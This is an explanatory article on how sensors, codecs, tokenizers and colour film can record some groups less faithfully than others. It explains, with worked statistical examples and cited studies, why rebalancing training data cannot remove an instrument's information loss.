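# Bias that enters through sensors, preprocessing and tokenizers, and what balanced training data cannot remove

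## How an input instrument can treat groups differently before a model learns

Bias in machine learning usually means that a system works better for some groups of people than for others. The common explanation, often correct, is that developers trained the model on too few people from one group. But a gap can also arise before training, in the devices and programs that capture and prepare the model's data. These include film and digital cameras, image compression programs, pulse oximeters (finger clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin) and the software that splits text into pieces for a language model. Any of them may represent one group less accurately or less efficiently than another.

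An *input instrument* is any device or program that turns the world into the data a model receives. *Instrument bias* is a systematic difference between groups in how faithfully or efficiently an input instrument records them. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on the design of AI systems, uses the second term more broadly, applying it to annotation tools and quality metrics as well as to filters and tokenizers. The definition here excludes annotation tools and quality metrics because they act on labels and scores rather than on the input.

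### From the world to the model

When a camera photographs a face for a face recognition model, light reflects off the skin, passes through a lens and falls on a sensor, which turns it into an electrical signal. This stage is called capture. Every sensor, like film, has a *dynamic range*, the span from darkest to brightest that it can record with detail. Anything darker comes out plain black and anything brighter comes out plain white, so the photographer, or more often the camera's software, has to choose an exposure (how much light to let in) that places the face inside that range.

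The next stage is processing, in which software corrects brightness and colour, then compresses the picture by discarding detail that a viewer is unlikely to miss. Another program finds the face and crops away the rest. Conversion then turns what remains into the form the model accepts, typically a small grid with three numbers at each point for red, green and blue. Training begins only after these stages, when an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the correct answers for many such grids. The boundaries between stages are loose in practice, since a digital sensor already produces numbers and typed text has almost no capture stage. The stages before training run again each time someone uses the finished system, so an instrument that records a group badly does so in the training data and in every later photograph.

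Someone must also decide what a correct recording is, and they do this through calibration. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration as establishing how an instrument's readings relate to known values, then using that relation to turn later readings into results. Measurement scientists distinguish this from adjusting the instrument, but in photography and much of engineering, *calibration* also covers adjusting an instrument until its output for a known reference is correct. The *reference target* is the known object, person or text used for the adjustment or test, such as the portraits called Shirley cards that photo laboratories used to balance their colour prints. Calibration shows that an instrument is accurate only for things that resemble the target. If the target represents one group's skin, voice or writing, the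 instrument can pass its test and still be wrong for everyone else.

### How a group loses out at each stage

Bias can enter at capture in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Braids, cornrows and locs can hold the electrodes away from the skin. Fakorede, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups* that this poor contact raises electrical resistance and can leave a signal too noisy to analyse. In *Design and Test Novel EEG Electrode Attachments for Type 4 Afro-textured Hairstyles*, Broor, Ogunniyi and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 adults with Type 4 hair, the most tightly coiled class in the usual typing system, using 16 electrodes in an ordinary cap and 16 with 3D-printed attachments that anchor in the hair. Twenty percent of the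 cap electrodes failed to reach the scalp, compared with 0.1% of those with attachments. Because the same people wore both, the difference comes from the equipment. The study included only people with Type 4 hair, so it does not measure the gap between groups.

Fakorede and colleagues compared 17 White participants with 17 from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups. They used brush-like electrodes that part the hair, and planned with participants beforehand how braids could leave the scalp exposed. They lost 8.29% of the data from the White participants and 9.88% from the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only nine people in the second group had textured hair, and nobody wore a standard cap for comparison. The result suggests that it is possible to record both groups almost equally well, but it doesn't show how much the brushes contributed.

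Telephone calls are an example of how processing can treat groups differently. Calls pass through a codec, a program that compresses speech for transmission and expands it at the other end, and many companies then feed the result to speech recognition software. Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025), in *On the Language and Gender Biases*, ran recordings of 630 American English speakers through several codecs and used a program to predict how listeners would rate each result against the original. Traditional telephone codecs preserved men's voices better than women's, with average scores more than one standard deviation apart. They found no comparable effect of race, age or regional dialect. Newer codecs that learn how to compress from recordings had a much smaller gender gap, but one of them preserved Romance languages somewhat better than Germanic ones, a difference that was far weaker in the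 telephone codecs.

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that both patterns arise because the fixed rules of telephone codecs suit the frequencies of male speech, while the learned codecs had too few languages in their training data. They measured predicted sound quality, not recogniser errors, so the size of the effect on transcripts remains unknown.

Text is the clearest case of unequal treatment at conversion. A *token* is a piece of text that a language model reads or writes, and providers usually charge by the token. It may be a word, part of a word or a single byte, the small unit in which computers store text. A *tokenizer* is the program that splits text into tokens before the model receives it. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) describes how developers build one. A procedure merges character sequences that occur often in a large body of text into single tokens. Rarer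 sequences stay in short pieces, down to single bytes for scripts that hardly appear. The resulting fixed vocabulary is in effect calibrated to the languages that made up that body of text.

Some tokenizers replace any text outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. *UNKs Everywhere* (Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues, 2020) measured this in multilingual BERT, an early Google model for about a hundred languages. For each of 21 languages, the researchers took the vocabulary of a tokenizer made for that language alone and checked which entries multilingual BERT's tokenizer could assemble from its own pieces. It could assemble all the English entries, but failed on 86% of the Amharic entries and 85% of those in Divehi, the language of the Maldives. Different Amharic words therefore became the same token. Across the languages, the model recognised names less well as the share of unknown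 entries rose (a correlation of about −0.8), but the worst-affected languages were also absent from its training text, so the correlation cannot isolate the tokenizer's effect.

Most tokenizers now avoid replacing text with unknown tokens. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) tested seven from 2023 and 2024 and found the problem in only one, Tucano, whose Brazilian developers designed it for Portuguese. Tucano replaced up to half of a text in non-Latin scripts with unknown tokens. The other six never produce them because they can fall back on bytes. Câmara runs a company that develops language models, but he published his counts and script, so others can check them. He also warns that unknown tokens can distort comparisons between languages, because a long passage reduced to one token appears to need little processing when the tokenizer has discarded its content.

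A tokenizer that can represent a text may still split its words into small pieces. Teklehaymanot, Yadeta and Nejdl (2026), in *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages*, report that XLM-R, a later multilingual model, can represent nearly every word of Amharic and of Tigrinya, a related language that shares its script. It averages 2.07 tokens per Amharic word and 3.13 per Tigrinya word.

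### Accuracy, price and failure to register

The most familiar harm from these faults is worse accuracy. Voice assistants, for example, have a component that decides when the speaker has finished, and developers tune it largely on people who do not stutter. It can therefore mistake a silent block in the middle of a sentence for the end, and the assistant then acts on half a command. In the Apple study *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected commands and dictation from 91 people who stutter. For participants with moderate to severe stutters, the system's word error rate (roughly, the share of words it got wrong) was 25.4%. The team retuned the end-of-speech component and the recogniser's settings, and removed repetitions from the transcripts. These changes reduced cut-offs by 79.1% and the word error rate to 9.9%, without a new speech model.

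A group may also get equally good results but pay more or wait longer for them. Language model providers charge by the token, responses take longer as tokens accumulate, and a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. Somide estimates that Amharic costs 7.4 times as much as English on OpenAI's GPT-5. Users can reduce this premium only by switching to another model. Accuracy tests would not detect this harm.

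Finally, an instrument may fail to register a person at all, as when an electrode never touches the scalp. Biometrics, the recognition of people by traits such as face or fingerprint, has formal measures for this. The ISO (2024) standard on differences between demographic groups covers the rates at which a system fails to enrol people and fails to acquire a usable sample, and lists them separately from recognition errors and processing time. Analysts often compute accuracy on usable samples only, which leaves these failures out. A fingerprint reader that gets no print from one in ten manual workers, and makes no errors on the rest, would score 100% by that method.

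### Who is in the data and how an instrument measures them

The standard vocabulary for locating such problems comes from Suresh and Guttag (2019, revised 2021). *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* identifies seven sources of harm in the life cycle of a machine-learning system, two of which matter most here. *Representation bias* occurs when the training sample under-represents part of the population, so the model generalises poorly to that part. *Measurement bias* arises in choosing, collecting or computing the features and labels that stand for what developers want to know, for instance when a measurement is more accurate for one group than for another.

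Two invented colleagues illustrate the difference. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women, so she adds records of women who had them, and the model improves. Her co-worker finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable, so he also collects more examples of women, but the model doesn't change. Its labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and the new examples have the same bias as the old ones.

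Suresh and Guttag describe data generation as a chain of functions. A sampling function *s* picks people from the population. A second function, *r*, maps each person's true features *X* to measured features *X′*, and a third, *t*, does the same for labels. Collecting more data changes *s*, but the new people still pass through the same *r* and *t*, so more data will "likely be ineffective" against measurement bias. Anyone who collects more data to fix a gap is therefore assuming that the measurements are acceptable.

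Their category is wider than instrument bias. It also includes human judgements, as in the hiring example, and poor stand-ins, such as arrests used to measure crime. Instrument bias is the part of *r* that a device or program causes.

A faulty instrument and unbalanced data can also cause each other. Fakorede and colleagues note that some EEG laboratories turn away people with certain hairstyles because they expect a poor signal, so a fault in the cap leads to a shortage of Black participants in the data. With tokenizers, the unbalanced data comes first. If a language is scarce in the text developers use to build the vocabulary, the tokenizer works less well on every later sentence in that language. "Balancing the data" could therefore mean balancing the model's training data or the tokenizer's.

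*Rebalancing* means changing the make-up of a model's training data in favour of under-represented groups. Developers may collect more examples from these groups, which is usually the most expensive option and the only one that adds new information. They may also resample, drawing a small group's existing examples more often, or reweight, making errors on that group count for more during training.

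Teklehaymanot and colleagues resampled their data by drawing each language with a probability proportional to *n*^α, where *n* is its number of lines and α was 0.5. An α of 1 would keep the original proportions, and an α of 0 would draw every language equally often. Their data were already almost balanced, so the share of Amharic rose only from 47.9% to 49.0%. If one language had a million lines and another had ten thousand, the same rule would raise the smaller one's share of the training examples from about 1% to about 9%.

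None of these methods changes what the instrument recorded for any one person, but they can still help against instrument bias. Whether they help depends on what the instrument did to the input. A *recoverable distortion* changes the input but still gives different readings for different true values, so a model with enough examples can learn to undo it. *Information loss* gives different true values the same reading, as multilingual BERT's unknown token does with Amharic words, so a model that has only that reading cannot reduce its error below a certain level.

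## What balancing the training data can and cannot correct

A model may make more errors for one group because an instrument is faulty, but also because the training data contain too few examples of that group or because the model is too simple to fit both groups at once. Developers need to tell these causes apart before deciding whether to rebalance the data. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) proposed a way to do this by applying an older result from statistics to each group separately.

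### Noise, bias and variance

The result is simplest for a model that predicts a number, such as a person's blood oxygen level, and that developers score by squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the truth. Suppose they train the same algorithm many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. For people who share the same inputs, call the true value *y* and the prediction from a single training run *ŷ*. Let *b* be the average true value among these people, which is the best prediction anyone could make from those inputs. Let *m* be the average of the predictions over all the runs. The expected squared error is then

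E[(y − ŷ)²] = E[(y − b)²] + (b − m)² + E[(m − ŷ)²]

where E means the average over people and training runs.

The first term is *noise*. People with identical inputs can have different true values, and no model can predict a difference that the inputs do not contain. A group's average noise is its *error floor*. The second term is *bias*, the distance between the algorithm's typical prediction and the best one. Bias in this technical sense is unrelated to unfairness, and it is usually large when the model is too simple. The third term is *variance*, which measures how much the predictions change from one training sample to another. The terms add up exactly because *b* and *m* are averages, so the positive and negative deviations around them cancel.

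Averaging over everyone in a group gives that group's noise *N*, bias *B* and variance *V*. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Chen and colleagues prove a similar formula for yes-or-no predictions. With these predictions, variance can reduce error, because an unstable model is sometimes right by luck where the typical prediction is wrong. The formula therefore needs extra weights.

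Rebalancing mainly affects variance, since more examples from a small group make predictions for that group steadier. It can also shift bias from one group to another, because a model too simple to fit both will better fit the group that counts for more in training. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when two groups share one model, data from either can improve predictions for both, but the same estimation error can harm predictions for one group more than the other if their inputs are distributed differently. Rebalancing cannot change the noise, which depends only on how the inputs relate to the truth.

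Chen and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that if two groups have different noise, a model can have equal expected errors for them only if it receives additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. For the errors to be equal, differences in bias and variance must exactly offset the difference in noise. The best possible model has no bias or variance, so it cannot offset that difference.

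For squared error, bias and variance cannot be negative, so if two groups have equal error, the group with the lower floor must carry extra error at least as large as the difference between the floors. Developers who want equal errors can either measure the worse-served group better or make predictions worse for the other one. The proposition is only about equality, so a model whose error is far above both floors can still improve a great deal for both groups with more data.

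### Two invented instruments

A hypothetical test reads 1 for healthy people and 2 for ill people in group A. Its readings are one point higher in group B, so healthy people get 2 and ill people get 3. The groups are the same size, and half of each is ill.

A model that receives only the reading can classify 1 and 3 correctly. But half the population reads 2, and half of those people are ill, so either classification of 2 is wrong for a quarter of the whole population. If the model classifies 2 as ill, it misdiagnoses every healthy member of B, which gives B an error rate of 50% and A a rate of zero. Reweighting the training data in favour of B switches the classification to healthy, so the model misses every ill member of A and makes no errors on B. If the model chooses at random, each group has an error rate of 25%, and the overall rate is still 25%.

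If the model also receives the person's group, or some other cue to it, it can learn that a reading of 2 means ill in A and healthy in B. The error then falls to zero, so the instrument's distortion is correctable. Subtracting one point from every reading in B would work equally well. Rebalancing can help here, because a model trained on few people from B cannot learn what a reading of 2 means for them.

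The example also shows that the error floor depends on which inputs are available. Chen and colleagues define the best prediction as one that may use the group as well as the other inputs. By that definition, this example has no noise, and the 25% error is bias from leaving the group out of the model's inputs. If nobody can supply the group, 25% is the lowest achievable error.

In a second example, the instrument clips some of its readings, as a camera does when part of a scene is too dark. In group A, it again reads 1 for healthy people and 2 for ill people. In group B, it does the same, except that it reads 1 for 40% of the ill people. Half of B is ill, so 20 of every 100 people in B are ill but get a reading of 1. The best rule is to treat 1 as healthy and 2 as ill, which misses those 20 people, so the error rate is 20% for B and zero for A.

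Giving the model each person's group doesn't help, because the 20 ill people it misses and the 50 healthy people share both a group and a reading. A million more records from B would have the same proportions. A developer could give ill members of B more weight, but once each one counts more than 2.5 times as much as a healthy member, a model that knows the group will call everyone in B ill. It would find the 20 people it had missed and misdiagnose the 50 healthy ones.

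A second measurement could help, depending on why the clipping happens. If it occurs at random on each measurement, testing people twice cuts the number missed from 20 to 8. If it always affects the same people, repeating the test doesn't help, and those people need a different instrument.

The statistician David Blackwell worked out a general test for this distinction in the 1950s. One instrument is at least as informative as another if its readings can be altered to imitate the other's without knowing the true values. Changing a random 40% of the 2s in A's readings to 1s imitates the clipped readings, but no procedure turns the clipped readings back into A's. In the first example, adding or subtracting one point converts the readings in either direction, so the instrument is equally informative about both groups.

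Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, used Blackwell's result to estimate the highest accuracy any classifier could reach while keeping the groups' error rates within a set distance of each other. On complete versions of standard datasets on income and reoffending, the best existing methods for equalising error rates came close to this limit. The researchers then randomly erased 10% of one group's entries and 10%, 50% or 70% of the other's, and filled the gaps with each feature's most common value. As more of one group's data disappeared, the limit fell, and so did the accuracy of one such method. Because the researchers erased the data themselves, the experiment shows how missing data affects the limit but doesn't measure how much harm real instruments do.

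### Reading the floor from learning curves

Nobody hands a developer the rules by which a real instrument fails. Chen and colleagues' practical test is to train the model on samples of increasing size, measure each group's error at each size, and fit a curve of the form

error(n) = α n^(−β) + δ

to each group, where *n* is the number of examples. The first term shrinks as data accumulate, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

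Suppose a group's error with n training examples from that group is δ + αn^(−0.5), where δ is the floor that more data cannot lower. If group A has α = 1 and δ = 5%, its error is 15% with 100 examples and 6% with 10,000. If group B has the same floor but α = 3, its error falls from 35% to 8%, and the gap between the groups falls from 20 points to 2. If B instead has α = 1 and a floor of 15%, its error falls from 25% to 16%, and the gap stays at 10 points. With 100 examples, the gap that more data would nearly close is twice as large as the one that more data would not reduce, so a single measurement of the gap doesn't show which remedy to use.

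The floor in the fitted curve includes bias as well as noise, so a curve can also level off because the model is too simple. Developers can check this by trying a more flexible model. The method assumes that additional data would come from the same source as the existing data.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to three tasks, with different results. The first model predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. It missed high earners more often among women than among men, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. From the fitted curves, the researchers estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and 8 in false alarms. The second model predicted book ratings from reviews, with a squared error of 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. The researchers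 concluded that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate this gap. The third model predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Some differences between ethnic groups narrowed with more data, but among cancer patients the error rate still ranged from 12% to 30% across groups.

When more data will not close a gap, the researchers suggest looking at which kinds of people it affects most to decide what else to measure. In the income data, these were executives and managers. The model missed 41% of the high-earning women in these jobs and 16% of the high-earning men. The researchers think the recorded variables may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories could help.

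The floor, δ, is hard to estimate precisely because the shrinking term dominates the curve at realistic sample sizes. No direct method is guaranteed to approach the true value without assumptions about the data. On the income data, a method based on comparing similar people gave a floor of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which suggests a real difference. A method based on the statistical distance between high and low earners gave 0.1% to 4% for men and 0.1% to 2.7% for women, so the two methods' ranges do not overlap for either group.

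Another way to estimate the floor is to ask people. If 40 of 50 people say that a picture shows a cat and 10 say that it does not, even the best classifier should be wrong about that kind of picture about 20% of the time, and averaging the minority share over many pictures gives the floor. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reports that the estimated floor for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, came out higher than the error of an existing model, which is impossible for a true floor. The voters had seen the pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels came from full-size pictures, so the votes reflected how hard the shrunken pictures were for people to read.

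Ushio and colleagues give a correction that approaches the right answer as data accumulate, provided that the votes rank the pictures correctly from least to most likely to show a cat. Comparing the floors of two groups would require correct rankings for both.

### Equal noise, unequal results

A gap can appear even when an instrument is equally noisy for everyone and so has no instrument bias. This is the main result of *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020). In the paper's set-up, each person has a true value *z*, and the model must predict *y* = β*z* + α (these letters are unrelated to those in the learning curve). The model receives only *x* = *z* + *u*, where *u* is random noise with the same distribution for everyone. It is a straight line fitted by least squares to unlimited data.

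That line is flatter than the true one. A very high reading is probably high partly by luck, so the best guess lies closer to the overall average. This correction is right for the population as a whole, but it pushes predictions down for a group whose true values are high and up for a group whose true values are low. Khani and Liang show that the groups' average residuals (the truth minus the prediction) differ by

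|Λ β Δμ|, where Λ = noise variance / (variance of z + noise variance)

Here Δμ is the difference between the groups' average true values, and the variance of *z* is taken over the whole training population.

In a simple example, *y* = *z*, the noise has variance 1, and two groups of equal size have true values that average 0 and 4, each with variance 1. The variance of *z* is 5 (1 within the groups and 4 between them), so Λ is 1/6 and the gap is 2/3. The fitted line is *ŷ* = (5/6)*x* + 1/3. Even with unlimited, perfectly balanced data, it overestimates the lower group and underestimates the higher group by a third of a point on average.

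The formulas also show what rebalancing achieves in this example. In the first row of the table, the higher group makes up only 10% of the training data.

| Training data and inputs | Average residual, lower group | Average residual, higher group | Squared error, lower group | Squared error, higher group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% lower, 10% higher; reading only | −0.12 | +1.05 | 0.60 | 1.68 |
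| 50% each; reading only | −0.33 | +0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Either mix; reading and group | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Balancing cuts the gap in residuals from 1.16 to 0.67, and no other mix of the two groups makes the gap smaller. Balancing also makes the squared errors equal, partly by raising the error of the group that had the lower one. An audit that compared only squared errors would find no problem, even though the model would still overestimate one group and underestimate the other.

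Telling the model which group each person belongs to removes the remaining gap and makes predictions more accurate for both groups, but people with the same true value then receive different predictions depending on their group. The new line is *ŷ* = *x*/2, plus 2 for members of the higher group. A person whose true value is 2 will on average receive a prediction of 1 in the lower group and 3 in the higher group. In Khani and Liang's example of an entrance exam, two equally knowledgeable students would receive different predicted scores because of the groups they belong to.

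The invented test that read one point too high for group B did not have this problem, because the model used group membership to correct the instrument, and people in the same condition received the same diagnosis whatever their group. In Khani and Liang's case, the instrument works the same way for everyone, and the model uses group membership as evidence about the person. Whether group membership is an acceptable input depends a good deal on which of these ways the model uses it. Khani and Liang relate the question to the legal idea of disparate treatment, under which a decision-maker avoids liability by disregarding traits such as race.

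A gap also lasts longer when the model uses group information. If the two groups' averages became equal, the model without group information would immediately have no gap in residuals, while the model with it would keep adding 2 points for one group. As retraining mixes in new data, that gap shrinks in proportion to the share of old data, so about a tenth of it would remain after nine new batches of the original size.

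Khani and Liang tested the theory by adding noise to real datasets. As noise increased, the gaps grew in crime figures for US communities, where the groups differed by race and had very different averages, but not in law students' grades divided by sex, where the averages were almost the same. They suggest measuring the same thing more than once so that developers can estimate the noise and correct for it.

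### Equality by making things worse

Developers can also force a model to have equal error rates across groups, by penalising gaps during training or by altering its answers afterwards. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that if two groups have equal error, the overall error cannot be lower than the floor of the harder group. In the clipping example, the best model has an overall error of 10%, but equal rates would require at least 20%. The model would have to give wrong answers to a fifth of group A to match group B, with no benefit to B. Philosophers and lawyers call this *levelling down*. Chen and colleagues consider it unjustifiable to deliberately randomise predictions in medical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

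Than also proves, for problems without noise, that in the worst case the ratio of one group's error to the other's is on average at least one quarter. Than concludes that learning from limited data makes some disparity unavoidable, but the theorem doesn't show this, because a model with equal errors has a ratio of one and also meets the condition.

Levelling down can also happen by accident. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared methods for making image classifiers fairer on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "eyeglasses". People labelled male formed one group and everyone else the other. The existing methods narrowed the gaps in standard fairness measures, but they lowered accuracy for both groups, including the one that was already worse off. These measures depend only on equality between groups, so a classifier that answers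 at random satisfies them perfectly. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the group where it performs worst.

Their explanation uses the same split into noise, bias and variance. Large neural networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so a rule requiring equal errors on those data is already nearly met and changes little. With noise and bias both near zero, the gap on new images comes almost entirely from variance, and the remedy is more varied data for the worst-served group, which they supplied by generating synthetic faces. When they divided people into four groups, by sex and by whether the label applied, and trained on 160,000 images, accuracy for the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

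Zietlow and colleagues justify assuming zero noise by pointing out that most image datasets record only one label per picture, so the labels never disagree. But that reflects how people build datasets, and a camera can still lose the detail that distinguishes two people with dark skin. A large network can then memorise the right label for every training image of people with dark skin and still fail on new ones, however many more images it is trained on.

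### Is bias a data problem?

Many researchers treat bias in machine learning as mainly a data problem, and some of the evidence supports them. Targeted data collection looked sufficient in Chen and colleagues' work on book reviews, and synthetic images helped the worst-served group in Zietlow and colleagues' experiment. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes the case for large, diverse and representative datasets as a truism among fairness researchers, but adds that nobody has worked out how to collect them in practice. One of its examples is a phone app for reporting potholes that undercounted them in poorer neighbourhoods, where fewer people had smartphones.

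In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Sara Hooker (2021) criticized the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. She pointed out that developers' choices also matter, such as how long they train the model and whether they use differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect individual records. Both choices can affect accuracy for groups with few examples, even when the dataset stays the same. Changing such choices may be less work than collecting comprehensive data.

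*Bias in the Machine?*, a 2026 paper on AI ethics, summarises Hooker's further argument that developers can repair a dataset only if they know in advance which attributes lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. The first condition is especially hard to meet when bias comes from input instruments, because the attribute that affects the device may not be the one recorded. An EEG dataset balanced by race, for instance, could still contain few people with hairstyles that prevent an ordinary cap from working well. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*, a 2021 article, agrees with Hooker for a different reason, because databases about people reflect existing inequalities and a perfectly balanced one is often impossible to obtain.

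Part of this disagreement comes from the word "data", which can mean the people in a dataset or what it records about them. Hooker's argument is strongest against the idea that changing the mix of people is enough. But the design choices she discusses act on bias and variance, and like rebalancing, they cannot lower the error floor, because they cannot restore information lost when a reading is clipped. Her approach can help more when a distortion is recoverable, since a developer can design a model that receives the cue it needs to correct the distortion.

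More recent experiments test how well rebalancing works with the data developers can actually get. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on the records of 1,000 intensive-care patients from each of 12 American hospitals, then added records of 1,000 patients from another hospital. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At another, accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell even when the extra records came from that same hospital.

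Across hospitals, the change in a group's share of the data was not significantly related to the change in its accuracy. Choosing the hospital with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients most resembled the target hospital's, did not reliably help either. Accuracy was related to the gap between the model's average prediction for a group and the group's true rate. The best results came from adding data and then adjusting the model's output scores to match observed frequencies, which calibrates the model rather than an instrument. Some of the erratic results may be chance, because each hospital's test set had only 400 patients. In a group that made up a tenth of them, one patient changes the accuracy by 2.5 points.

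Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, kept the amount of data fixed and changed only the mix of groups. They used chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and images of handwritten digits. For each way of dividing the data into two groups, they continued training a partly trained model on 11 datasets, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Across that range, accuracy on a group changed by between 0 and 14 percentage points. Accuracy on older patients' X-rays was the same whether the added training data contained only older patients or none. For the skin photographs, leaving out one of the source collections lowered accuracy on images from that collection by almost 10%.

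Which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data could be predicted from how differently the partly trained model represented the two groups internally. If it represented them similarly, what it learned from one also worked for the other. The usual explanations, that a group was rare in the earlier training data or that the model had started out worst on it, did not predict the benefit, and such groups often gained nothing. The model's representations generally differed more between groups defined by how an image was taken than between groups defined by who was in it. When the researchers adapted two large radiology models, balancing by sex or race had little effect, but balancing by procedure type or X-ray angle raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points.

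For input instruments, this is a reason to record the device and its settings alongside each person's demographic group. A group may still be poorly served even if its accuracy does not change with its share of the training data. In the clipping example, group B's error rate is 20% whether its members make up all of the training data or none of it, because the rule a model learns from group A alone is already the best available rule for B.

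## Colour film and the Shirley cards

From the 1950s to the 1990s, photo laboratories adjusted their colour photo printers by comparing test prints with the Shirley card, a reference picture from Kodak. For most of that time, the woman in the picture was white. People with dark skin often looked ashen, muddy or almost featureless in the prints. The card, which popular accounts tend to blame, helped technicians adjust only the printer, but a colour print also depends on the film in the camera. Technicians could reset a printer and print a picture again if its colours were wrong, but no printer setting could bring back detail in a face that the film had not recorded.

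### How colour negative film records light

Kodak introduced Kodacolor, its first colour negative film for ordinary customers, in 1942. *Chromogenic Characterization* (Weaver and Long, 2009) explains the chemistry. The film has three main gelatin layers containing silver halide crystals, which change slightly when light strikes them. The top layer responds to blue light, the middle one to green and the bottom one to red. A chemical developer turns the changed crystals into metallic silver and is oxidised in the process. The oxidised developer then reacts with substances in the gelatin called dye couplers to form yellow dye in the blue-sensitive layer, magenta in the green and cyan in the red. Later baths remove the silver and leave the dye. More dye forms where the scene is brighter, so the brightest parts of the scene are darkest on the negative. Shining light through the negative onto paper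 with similar layers reverses the tones and colours again.

Photographers measure how dark a point on the negative is by its *density*:

D = log₁₀(light shining on the negative / light passing through it)

Film with a density of 1 lets through a tenth of the light, and film with a density of 2 lets through a hundredth. A graph of density against the logarithm of the exposure, called the film's characteristic curve, looks like a stretched S. The middle is nearly straight, so equal ratios of brightness in the scene give equal steps in density. The curve flattens at the bottom, in a region called the toe. A crystal has to absorb several photons before it will develop, and hardly any crystals absorb enough in the darkest parts of a scene, so two shadows of different brightness end up with almost the same density.

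*Latitude* is how far a photographer can over- or underexpose a film and still get a good print. Colour negative film has much more latitude for overexposure than for underexposure, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Mueller's *History Of How Film & Camera Tech Evolved*. Slight underexposure therefore does the most harm to the darkest parts of the scene.

A Kodak data sheet (1997) gives typical densities for Vericolor III, a film for portraits and weddings. On a correctly exposed negative, the brightest part of the forehead should read between 1.05 and 1.35 through a red filter for a light complexion, and between 0.75 and 1.15 for a dark one. The midpoints differ by 0.25, and colour negative film typically gains about 0.6 in density for every tenfold increase in light, so the lighter forehead reflects roughly 2.6 times as much light. A grey card, which reflects about 18% of the light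 that falls on it, should read between 0.73 and 0.93, slightly lower than most dark foreheads. On this film, then, the bright parts of a dark face were well clear of the toe in good lighting, and the shaded side of the face was the part at risk. Kodak advised photographers to treat the forehead readings "only as a guide" because skin varies so much, and to measure the grey card instead.

### Setting the printer

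Until 1954, Kodak sold nearly all the colour film used in the United States, and the price included developing and printing. Then the federal government acted against its monopoly, and independent laboratories needed their own printers. Ray DeMoulin, who ran Kodak's photo technology division, said in an NPR report, KALW's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014), that Kodak built a smaller printer, the S5, and sent laboratories a kit with a finished colour print and negatives of the same picture.

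A technician developed one of these negatives in the laboratory's own chemicals, printed it on the laboratory's own paper and compared the result with Kodak's print. If the copy was too dark, the printer was giving the paper too much light. If the woman's white dress looked yellow, the paper was getting too much blue light, which forms the yellow dye, so the technician reduced it. According to Priceonomics, the strength of the developing chemicals and the timing of each step also affected the colours. The technician kept making corrections and new prints until the two pictures matched, and then began feeding in customers' films.

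Lorna Roth, a communication scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, produced the research that is the main source on the cards. She writes in *A Matter of Skin* (ZUM, 2016) that the woman wore high-contrast clothing and posed among colour charts and a grey scale, and that the cards often carried the word "normal". Bob Shanebrook, a former Kodak employee, writes in *Kodak's Shirley*, a thread on the film photography forum Photrio, that Kodak made thousands of the Shirley negatives at several exposures, some normal and others deliberately too light or too dark. A laboratory could therefore check how its printer handled both perfect negatives and customers' mistakes.

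The procedure made laboratories consistent with one another. Technicians could still change the settings for an individual picture, which a print of a dark-skinned person might well need, but most one-hour laboratories didn't do this because they competed on speed and price. Everard Williams Jr., a photography teacher who worked in one in the 1980s, remembers customers of every background and a queue at the door in an interview for the 99% Invisible podcast episode *Shirley Cards*.

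A printer setting that suits light skin can be wrong for dark skin because the curves of the three layers are not perfectly parallel. If the curves diverge towards the shadows, a print can have accurate light tones and tinted dark ones. This may explain why, according to a former Kodak engineer in *White skin bias in old stock film*, another Photrio thread, African American skin often looked distinctly purple on other companies' films. A technician could reset the printer to remove the tint from a dark face, but this would shift the colour of the lighter parts of the picture in the opposite direction.

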